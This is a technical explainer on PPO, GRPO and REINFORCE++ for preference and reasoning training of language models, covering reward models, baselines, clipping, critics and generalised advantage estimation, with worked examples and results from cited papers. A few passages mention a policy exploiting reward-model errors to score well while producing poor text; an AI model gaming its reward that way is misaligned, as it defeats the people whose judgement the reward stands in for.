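# PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ for aligning language models: stability and sample cost

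## The training step that the three methods share

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and REINFORCE++ train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring function rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers run this step late in training, on a model that can already follow instructions. When the scores come from a model of human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or preference training for short.

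PPO, the oldest of the three methods, was introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), who designed it for simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later applied it to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) documents the best-known early case, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a less resource-intensive substitute for PPO in mathematical reasoning. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, first posted in January 2025) proposed another way to remove PPO's most resource-intensive component. Both later methods keep PPO's central formula and change one of its inputs, so a description of one method largely applies to all three.

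### How preferences become a reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ denotes the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ when the model's weights are $\theta$.

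Preference training starts from a policy that developers have fine-tuned on example answers. Developers then compare answers to get a score for those that have no single correct form. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

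A second network, the *reward model*, learns from many such pairs to read a prompt and a response and return one number, $r(x,y)$. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

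Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Any two contractors agreed on roughly 73% of comparisons, so the reward model learned from labels that people often disagree on.

That loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward does not change it. The InstructGPT team therefore had to set the zero point by hand, and shifted the rewards so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the loss either. Only the network's shared weights tie the rewards for different prompts together, and only to some extent. A reward of 2 on one prompt and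 0 on another is therefore weak evidence that the first response is better.

### The loop

With a reward model in hand, the reinforcement learning itself is a cycle that runs hundreds or thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the current policy write one or more responses to each.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Compute how probable the same tokens are under the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting policy, and penalise the policy for moving away from it.
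4. Convert each score into an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the response did than one should have expected.
5. Take one or more gradient steps on the policy, discard the responses and begin again.

The prompts need no human labels. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, and the reward model scored all the responses. People compare responses beforehand to provide training data for the reward model, so the loop itself requires only computation.

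The penalty in the third step usually takes the form

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved. Without the penalty the text loses coherence, according to Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, a study of simpler alternatives to PPO in preference training. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement, and a policy that moves far enough will find responses that score well and read badly.

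The loop can also use a *verifiable reward*, a score computed by a program instead of a reward model. For a mathematics problem, the program can compare the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem it can run tests. Lambert stresses in the course slides for *Lecture 3* that the algorithms stay the same and only the source of the reward changes. Checking correctness leaves the model less to exploit, so practitioners often weaken the KL penalty or drop it. Checkers also tend to return 0 or 1, whereas a reward model returns a continuous score. Ties are therefore common, and four responses to an easy problem may all earn exactly 1.

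Some published results fall between the two kinds. *DeepSeekMath* trained a reward model to score each response, but derived the model's training data from a rule that checked answers. The learned reward therefore approximates correctness rather than human preference, so GRPO's first results are poor evidence about preference training.

### From scores to a gradient

The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average of $R(x,y)$ over responses that the policy itself writes. For one prompt,

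$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

The sum runs over every possible response, which nobody can enumerate. Differentiating it directly does not help, because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution and one cannot draw samples from it. The way out is an identity from elementary calculus, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Treating each response's reward as a fixed number,

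$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so one can estimate it by sampling a few and averaging. This is the *policy gradient*, and the algorithm that follows it directly is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make response $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to move. Since a response's probability is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient breaks up into one term per token:

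$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A training method can treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward, or each token as a separate action with its own estimated value. PPO does the second. Ahmadian and colleagues argue for the first in preference training, because the reward model scores only finished responses.

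### Baselines, bias and variance

The unmodified formula has a weakness in preference training. If every reward is positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones. Bad responses become less likely only because good ones get a bigger push, and this effect is reliable only over a great many samples.

The remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the *baseline*, from the reward. So long as $b$ does not depend on which response the policy sampled, the expected gradient is unchanged:

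$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always sum to 1, so when the weights change, the changes in probability sum to zero. The baseline can differ between prompts and, in the token-by-token view, can depend on the text written so far, but it cannot depend on the choice being evaluated. The average reward of the *other* responses to the same prompt meets this condition, but an average that includes the response's own reward does not, because it changes with the response.

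The *bias* of a gradient estimate is the gap between its expected value and the true gradient. Its *variance* measures how much the estimate scatters around that expected value from one batch to the next. Averaging over more independent samples reduces variance (four times as many halve the standard deviation) but leaves the bias of equally biased estimates unchanged. The proof above shows that a legitimate baseline adds no bias. Its benefit is lower variance, and a toy case shows the size of the effect.

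Suppose a policy can give only two responses, each with probability one half, and a single weight controls the balance, so that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Let their rewards be 5 and 4. A one-sample estimate of the gradient is then either $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ or $4 \times (-0.5) = -2$. These average to the true gradient, 0.25, but each is off by 2.25, and the estimate has the wrong sign half the time. Subtracting a baseline of 4.5 from each reward changes the estimates to $0.5 \times 0.5$ and $-0.5 \times (-0.5)$. Both equal 0.25, so the variance is zero.

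Adding 100 to both rewards makes them 105 and 104. The reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so this shift reflects no change in people's preferences. The true gradient is still 0.25, but without a baseline the estimates are now 52.5 and −52. A baseline that tracks the typical reward removes the effect of the shift.

To reduce variance, the baseline $b$ has to track the typical reward. For a model with one weight, writing $g$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the variance of a one-sample estimate is $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2 g^2]$ minus the square of the true gradient. Only the first term depends on $b$. It is smallest at $b = \mathbb{E}[g^2 R]/\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, an average of the rewards weighted by $g^2$, and grows as $b moves away from that value in either direction. A baseline far from the rewards can therefore make the estimate noisier than having no baseline. In practice, people aim for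 the expected reward, which is simpler and usually close to the optimal value. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ differ mainly in their choice of baseline.

Researchers disagree about how much variance matters for language models. Older work reported that REINFORCE was too noisy for text generation, where each step offers tens of thousands of possible tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues reply that those results came from models with random or weak starting weights. A pre-trained, fine-tuned model puts nearly all its probability on a handful of tokens at each step, so they think the remaining noise is seldom worth reducing at the expense of added bias. They tested this by varying the PPO setting that trades bias against variance, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The least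 biased, noisiest setting reached the highest reward, and reward fell steadily as bias increased. Reward here was the reward model's score during training, so the experiment is evidence about optimisation more than about whether people liked the outputs.

### The clipped objective

Writing the responses is slow, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on one batch before sampling again. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and the derivation above assumed that it was. The standard correction weights each token by its *importance ratio*,

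$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it sampled the batch. This is a different model from the reference model, which never changes during training. The ratio is 1 at the start of each batch, and there the gradient of $\rho_t A_t$, with $A_t$ for the token's advantage, equals $A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The first step is thus the policy gradient with a baseline, exactly as before.

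Later steps are riskier, since nothing in $\rho_t A_t$ discourages the optimiser from raising the ratio without limit. Schulman and colleagues put in a stop:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. With the typical $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Training maximises $L$.

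Consider, for example, a token that had probability 0.20 when the policy sampled it and has an advantage of +1. After one step its probability is 0.22, so the ratio is 1.1. This is inside the clipping range, so the clipped and unclipped terms both equal 1.1 and the gradient keeps raising the token's probability. If further steps raise the probability to 0.26, the ratio becomes 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum of the two is then 1.2, a constant with zero gradient, so the token contributes nothing more until the next batch.

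With an advantage of −1, clipping takes effect at the lower end of the range. The term becomes flat once the ratio falls below 0.8, when the token's probability has already dropped by more than 20%. At a ratio of 1.3, the minimum of −1.3 and −1.2 is −1.3, the unclipped term, so the gradient remains and pushes the probability back down. Taking the minimum therefore removes the gradient only when the ratio has moved past the limit in the desired direction. As the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, clipping does not keep the ratio inside the range. It only stops a token's own term from pushing the ratio further once it passes the limit, and updates driven by other tokens can still move it outside the range.

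Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the objective scored 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint. One task with a very low score made the second figure negative. The gap shows why PPO uses clipping, but the policies were small networks trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how often a pre-trained language model needs clipping.

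GRPO and REINFORCE++ both use this objective. Plain REINFORCE has no importance ratio or clipping, but REINFORCE++ adds both. The effect of clipping depends on the number of gradient steps per batch. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives one to four as common practice. The main GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, so the ratio was still 1 when the gradient was computed and clipping had no effect.

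### Where the methods part

The three methods compute the advantage $A_t$ differently. PPO trains a *critic*, an additional network that predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares them. REINFORCE++ normalises its advantages using the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. One variant of it first subtracts the average reward of each prompt's group of responses.

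| Method | Source of the advantage | Minimum responses per prompt | Networks trained in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Rewards measured against a critic's predictions | 1 | Policy and critic |
| GRPO | Rewards measured against the same prompt's group | 2 | Policy |
| REINFORCE++ | Rewards measured against the whole batch | 1 (2 in the variant with a group baseline) | Policy |

In preference training, each method also uses a frozen reward model and a frozen reference model, so PPO uses four models in total and the other two methods use three.

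A small example makes the differences concrete. A batch holds two prompts with four responses each, and the reward model has returned these scores:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Prompt B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This example ignores the KL penalty, so these scores are the full rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person would prefer the best response over the worst about 55% of the time for prompt A and about 88% of the time for prompt B. This raises two questions about how to compute advantages. The first is whether the small differences within prompt A should change the policy as much as the large ones within prompt B. The second is whether prompt A's responses should get higher advantages because they score around 2 while prompt B's score around 0, given that the reward model was trained only on comparisons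 between responses to the same prompt.

### Stability and sample cost as measurements

People who compare these methods mostly claim that one is more stable or needs fewer samples. Both claims are testable once "stable" and "sample" are defined.

*Stability* is a property of a set of runs. Measuring it requires repeating the training with several random seeds and with moderate changes to settings such as the learning rate and the penalty strength $\beta$, then recording how many runs reach the expected score, how widely the final scores spread, and how many runs collapse (a lasting drop in score) or show a KL divergence that climbs without levelling off. A smooth curve from one seed is therefore little evidence of stability. The reward model's score is not enough by itself either, since it can keep rising while the policy exploits the model's errors. The KL divergence and an outside judgement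 of quality, such as the share of comparisons won against a fixed opponent, are also needed. Stability is different from low gradient variance, which concerns a single update, because a gradient estimate with low variance but a large bias can lead every seed smoothly to the same poor result.

*Sample cost* is the amount of sampling a method needs to reach a given score. The unit has to be explicit because a method's sample cost can be low in one unit and high in another. Hu and colleagues describe batches of 1,024 responses. Such a batch uses 1,024 prompts with one response per prompt, or 256 prompts with four. Both batches need the same number of reward evaluations and, if the responses are equally long, the same number of generated tokens.

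A claim that one method needs fewer samples than another also means little without a target score. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games and counted wins in two ways from the same runs. By average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learning, PPO won 30 games and ACER 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, which favours the final result, ACER won 28 and PPO 19. PPO needed fewer samples to become fairly good, but ACER finished ahead on more games.

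## Estimating advantages with a critic: PPO

PPO takes its baseline from the critic, which predicts the eventual reward at every token, so each token can have its own advantage. The critic is a second large network that PPO must keep updating as the policy changes. PPO can collapse when the critic's predictions are badly wrong, and much of the work since 2025 concerns how to prevent this.

### From rewards to advantages

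A critic usually has the policy's architecture, except that its last layer returns one number per position instead of probabilities for the next token. It resembles a reward model, and many developers initialise it from one. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward model stays frozen, while the critic estimates the expected reward under the current policy and so needs an update after every batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in preference training the critic's prediction also has to include the KL penalty.

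Write $s_t$ for the prompt together with the response's first $t-1$ tokens, and $V(s_t)$ for the critic's prediction at that point. PPO first spreads the reward over the $T$ tokens of the response. Every token carries its own share of the KL penalty,

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the last token also carries the reward model's score $r(x,y)$. The *temporal-difference error* (TD error) then compares the prediction before a token with the prediction after it:

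$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_{T+1}) = 0.$$

A positive error means that the response looked more promising after token $t$ than before it. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) adds up the errors from token $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Code can compute this in one pass from the last token of the response to the first, using $A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$. The general formula also has a discount factor for distant rewards, which researchers usually set to 1 for language models.

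Many implementations next normalise the advantages, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, gives the reason: without this step, a batch with uniformly high or low rewards can produce an outsized gradient. The policy then takes its step on the clipped objective. The critic, with weights $\phi$, takes a step that reduces its squared error

$$\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat G_t\big)^2, \qquad \hat G_t = A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t),$$

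where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction stored when the policy sampled the response, and $A_t$ is the advantage before normalisation. At $\lambda = 1$ the target $\hat G_t$ is simply the reward that the response went on to earn. Below 1, it is partly made of the critic's own earlier predictions.

### How credit reaches early tokens

Suppose a five-token response receives a single reward of 1 at the end, with no KL penalty. The critic predicts 0.4 until the third token, which raises its prediction to 0.8.

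| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| TD error | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and each token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made just before that token. Tokens 1 and 2 get as much credit as token 3, although the critic's prediction did not rise after either of them. At $\lambda = 0.95$, credit shrinks by 5% for each step back. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantages equal the TD errors, and only tokens 3 and 5 get credit.

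Over five tokens the choice hardly matters. Collecting the terms for a response whose only reward $R$ comes at the end shows what happens over longer ones:

$$A_t = \lambda^{T-t} R \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1} V(s_{t+k}) \;-\; V(s_t).$$

The first two terms form a weighted average of the real reward and the critic's later predictions, with weights that sum to 1. At the common default of $\lambda = 0.95$, the real reward has a weight of 0.81 for the first of five tokens, 0.006 for a token 100 steps from the end, and about two in ten million for the first token of a 300-token chat reply. The training signal for the opening of even a moderately long answer therefore comes almost entirely from the critic.

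### What a wrong prediction does

In the running example, prompt A's four responses scored 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and prompt B's scored −1, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and that the critic predicts 1.9 throughout every response to A and 0.2 throughout every response to B. The advantages before normalisation are:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
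| Prompt A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt B | −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The critic has removed most of the gap between the prompts, which helps because the reward model's scores are only weakly comparable across prompts. The differences between responses to the same prompt are still small for A and large for B. But the critic's predictions are slightly off. The average score for A was 2.0, so the baseline of 1.9 is too low, and no response to A gets a negative advantage.

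At $\lambda = 1$, such errors add noise but no bias, because the prediction $V(s_t)$ depends only on the text before token $t$ and is therefore a valid baseline however inaccurate it is. The noise can be large. If the critic predicted 0 for prompt A, which is equivalent to having no baseline, the mean square of that prompt's advantages would rise from 0.015 to about 4.

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's errors bias the gradient, because the advantage of token $t$ includes predictions made after the policy chose that token. Suppose the critic's predictions are one point too high for any response that opens with an apology. At $\lambda = 1$ this doesn't change the apology's advantage, because the inflated predictions come later and cancel. At $\lambda = 0.95$, with 100 tokens still to come, the formula above gives the apology an extra advantage of 0.99. The policy then learns to apologise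 even if apologies don't affect the reward, and more samples make it learn this more reliably.

If the critic is perfectly accurate, no value of $\lambda$ causes bias, and lowering $\lambda$ can reduce the noise. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore depends on how much we trust the critic. In the preference-training experiment described earlier, Ahmadian and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and got the highest reward at $\lambda = 1$.

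### Why critics fail in long responses

The clearest diagnosis comes from work on mathematical reasoning, where models write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They started with settings common in preference training, initialising the critic from a reward model and using $\lambda = 0.95$. The model's responses soon became much shorter, and its accuracy fell.

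They traced the shortening to the critic's initialization from the reward model. A reward model is trained to score only finished responses, and it tends to give low scores to text that breaks off early. A critic initialized from it therefore predicts a low value at the start of a response and higher values as the response gets longer. Each increase produces a positive TD error, even if the response has not improved. GAE sums these errors from each token onward, so it inflates the advantages of the earliest tokens most, and this bias towards early tokens made the responses shorter.

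Their remedy is *value pretraining*. Before policy training begins, the developer freezes the policy, samples responses from it, and trains the critic on their rewards with $\lambda = 1$. The critic's loss fell quickly while its predictions moved into the right range, then slowly as it learned which text leads to success. Stopping during the fast phase would lose much of the benefit. After 100 steps of policy training, the model scored 20.6% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop at 150 steps to overfitting.

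The other failure lies in the critic's targets. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the target for an early token in a long response contains almost none of the real reward, so the critic is trained mostly on its own predictions and its mistakes persist. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets and about 0.95 for the policy's advantages. They call PPO with both remedies VC-PPO. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%.

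The paper also offers a proof that using separate $\lambda$ values for the policy and the critic adds no bias to the policy gradient. However, the proof removes only the subtracted prediction $V(s_t)$, which adds no bias anyway. Predictions for later states remain in the advantage estimate, so an inaccurate critic still biases the policy gradient whenever the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1.

A fixed $\lambda$ also treats responses of different lengths differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, tied the policy's $\lambda$ to the response length $L$:

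$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

With their $\alpha$ of 0.05, $\lambda$ is 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The real reward then reaches back over roughly the last $\alpha L$ tokens, which is only 5% of the response at any length. Early tokens still depend on the critic, so the method needs a good one. For replies shorter than 20 tokens, this $\alpha$ makes $\lambda$ negative, so using the formula on chat data requires a lower limit on $\lambda$.

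The 2025 ablations, all on AIME with checkable answers, give an idea of how much each remedy contributed:

| Remedy removed | Source | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | Yue and colleagues | 60 | 11 |
| Separate lambdas | Yue and colleagues | 60 | 33 |
| Separate lambdas | Yuan and colleagues | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| Length-adaptive lambda | Yue and colleagues | 60 | 45 |

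Ordinary PPO scored 5 in the *VAPO* experiments, and three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 to 61. The full method has four further changes, and removing any one of them lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. One change was to sample 16 responses for each of 512 prompts instead of one response for each of 8,192. Removing it lowered the score by 5 points, so sampling several responses to the same prompt helped even with a good critic.

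In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached similar accuracy to VC-PPO with a simpler recipe. They set $\lambda$ to 1, dropped the KL penalty and skipped critic pretraining, starting the critic from the base model with a random output layer. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. Training reward rose quickly and settled near 0.8 at $\lambda = 1$, while at $\lambda = 0.95$ it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. They reported only training curves for this comparison, not benchmark scores.

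This seems to conflict with the results of Yuan and colleagues, who kept the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 and varied only the policy's. They got 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. How the critics were initialized probably explains much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues pretrained theirs, so its predictions were useful from the start. The *Open-Reasoner-Zero* critic started untrained, and a $\lambda$ below 1 would have let its errors affect the policy updates. That project also used 8,192 responses for each policy update (128 prompts with 64 responses each), which averages out much of the extra noise from $\lambda = 1$.

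In preference training, unlike in these experiments, scores are continuous and the KL penalty gives every token a small reward. Answers are also usually shorter. PPO worked for years in preference training with the same practices that failed in long reasoning. But using a reward model as the critic can still produce unwarranted advantages, and checking for them before training takes only a few batches.

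### Measuring the critic: explained variance

*Explained variance* measures how much of the variation in rewards the critic predicts. With $G_t$ for the reward that the response actually earned from token $t$ onwards,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(G_t)}.$$

An explained variance of 1 means that the predictions track the rewards exactly, 0 means that they do no better than a constant, and a negative value means that they add noise. Both ByteDance papers advise pretraining the critic until its loss and explained variance are low. The advice on explained variance must be a slip or use a different convention, because higher is better under this definition.

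In the running example the rewards have a variance of 1.25 and the critic's errors a variance of 0.275, so the explained variance is 0.78. The critic reaches this figure even though it makes the same prediction for every response to a prompt. Predicting each prompt's average exactly would raise it only to 0.80. Most of the variation in reward lies between the two prompts, so a critic can have high explained variance without predicting which responses to a prompt score well. To test whether it can predict this, one can sample several responses to each of a few held-out prompts and compute explained variance within each prompt. It should be about zero at the first token and rise as more of the response is generated.

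Constant errors in the critic's predictions also don't affect explained variance. Adding 5 to every prediction in the example leaves explained variance at 0.78 but lowers every advantage by 5. This error can be detected from the mean advantage before normalisation, which should stay close to zero.

Explained variance is informative only when it is computed against the rewards that responses actually earned. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a critic on targets with $\lambda = 0.99$ and computed explained variance against those same targets. It rose almost to 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic could easily match them without predicting the real rewards.

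### Critics in 2026

Several research groups returned to critics in 2026, partly because a critic can work with one response per prompt. Methods that compare responses within a group have to wait for the slowest response, which is a problem when a model uses tools for many turns and some attempts take far longer than others.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced SAO, a method for this setting, and used it in training the open model GLM-5.2. Their critic receives no reference answer. They pretrained it on a large corpus, updated it twice for every policy update, and froze its attention layers, whose gradients had been unstable. They set the critic's $\lambda$ to 1 and used a length-adaptive $\lambda$ for the policy, with $\alpha = 1.5$, so that the final reward keeps about half its weight in the policy's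 advantage estimate even at the first token. In the main mathematics experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved problems using Python, with 128 responses per batch.

| Run | AIME 2025 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All of the critic's layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| No critic, average of each prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8 | 55.3 |
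| GRPO with the same clipping rule | 93.5 | 70.8 |

GRPO with its usual clipping scored 84.2% and 54.8% before collapsing after about 160 steps. The clipping rule therefore accounts for most of the gap between that run and SAO, and the critic contributes closer to 4 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, SAO reached 29.8% and GRPO with the same clipping reached 27.0%. These figures average repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so they give little evidence of how much the gap would vary between seeds.

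Hou and colleagues also ran a test closer to preference training. A language model scored short pieces of writing for quality and style, and the preferred style changed twice during the run. With the critic, reward recovered quickly after each change. With an average of the last 128 rewards as the baseline, it recovered more slowly and to a lower level, because the average still contained rewards given under the old style. The test suggests a critic helps when the reward criteria change during training, but a preference run normally keeps its reward model fixed. Hou and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to smaller models or to ordinary preference training.

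Training with one response per prompt may not require a critic. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FlashREINFORCE* that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates with only the batch average as a baseline.

Qi and colleagues ran a more controlled test, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. A sound method should have reached nearly full reward, so failure would point to the optimiser. PPO's reward collapsed even at $\lambda = 1$. Replacing its clipping rule with one based on absolute changes in probability prevented the collapse, but training became unstable again when they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.99. They then used that setting to stress-test changes to the critic.

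One change limits the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. An ordinary output layer can return any number, and theirs predicted values well outside the range from 0 to 1 although every reward was 0 or 1. If $z$ is the output of that layer, the bounded prediction is

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right).$$

This made training stable at 0.99, and training the critic on the real rewards ($\lambda = 1$) made it even more stable. A reward model's scores have no fixed range, so in preference training a developer would first have to clip or rescale them, which changes the reward the policy optimises.

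Qi and colleagues also dropped the normalisation of advantages. As a policy approaches its best performance, its advantages and updates should shrink, but dividing by a shrinking standard deviation turns the remaining noise into full-sized updates. Subtracting the batch mean can also change an advantage's sign. In the running example, the mean is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.52, so normalisation moves the worst response to prompt A from 0 to about +0.1. On the small dataset, removing normalisation kept the advantages small and improved accuracy on unseen problems. On a dataset of 40,300 problems the gain was modest, which they think is probably because training had not yet converged. Preference runs usually stop well before the policy has maximised the reward, so the case for dropping normalisation is weaker there.

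The full recipe, BPCO, adds a length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 0.4$. It beat an earlier critic recipe in every comparison while using one response per prompt. It was also compared with a group method that used 16 responses per prompt and the same total number of responses. BPCO did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and one 30-billion-parameter model, and about equally well with another. Qi and colleagues present most of these results as curves, and the comparison does not count the critic's memory and computation.

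Their last experiment is the most relevant to preference training. A frozen language model scored open-ended answers from a 4-billion-parameter model against a written rubric for each prompt. BPCO's critic let it learn in fewer training steps than the group method, but the group method eventually reached the same score.

### Critics that see the answer

A critic can read information that the policy never sees, because the critic is only needed during training. According to *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), this adds no bias at $\lambda = 1$ as long as the extra information is independent, given the text so far, of the token that the policy is about to choose. A reference answer meets this condition because it existed before the response, but the response's later tokens and its reward do not.

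They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with $\lambda = 1$ throughout and compared an ordinary critic, an informed critic with extra information and, where there were several responses per prompt, a group average. The informed critic received the correct answer in a set of short reasoning tasks and the solved grid in sudoku. Training with it produced the highest training reward in all four experiments, each with two or three seeds. The largest gain was in sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid is still correct.

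Preference training usually has no reference answer, because many different replies to a request can be good, so the gains in sudoku and mathematics are poor guides to it. The fourth experiment, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, is more useful because the informed critic saw the other three responses to the same prompt and their rewards, which any preference run with several responses per prompt can supply. This critic did better than the group average, while the ordinary critic did slightly worse. Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, a baseline that mixes the group average with the critic's prediction and gives the critic more weight when it predicts rewards well.

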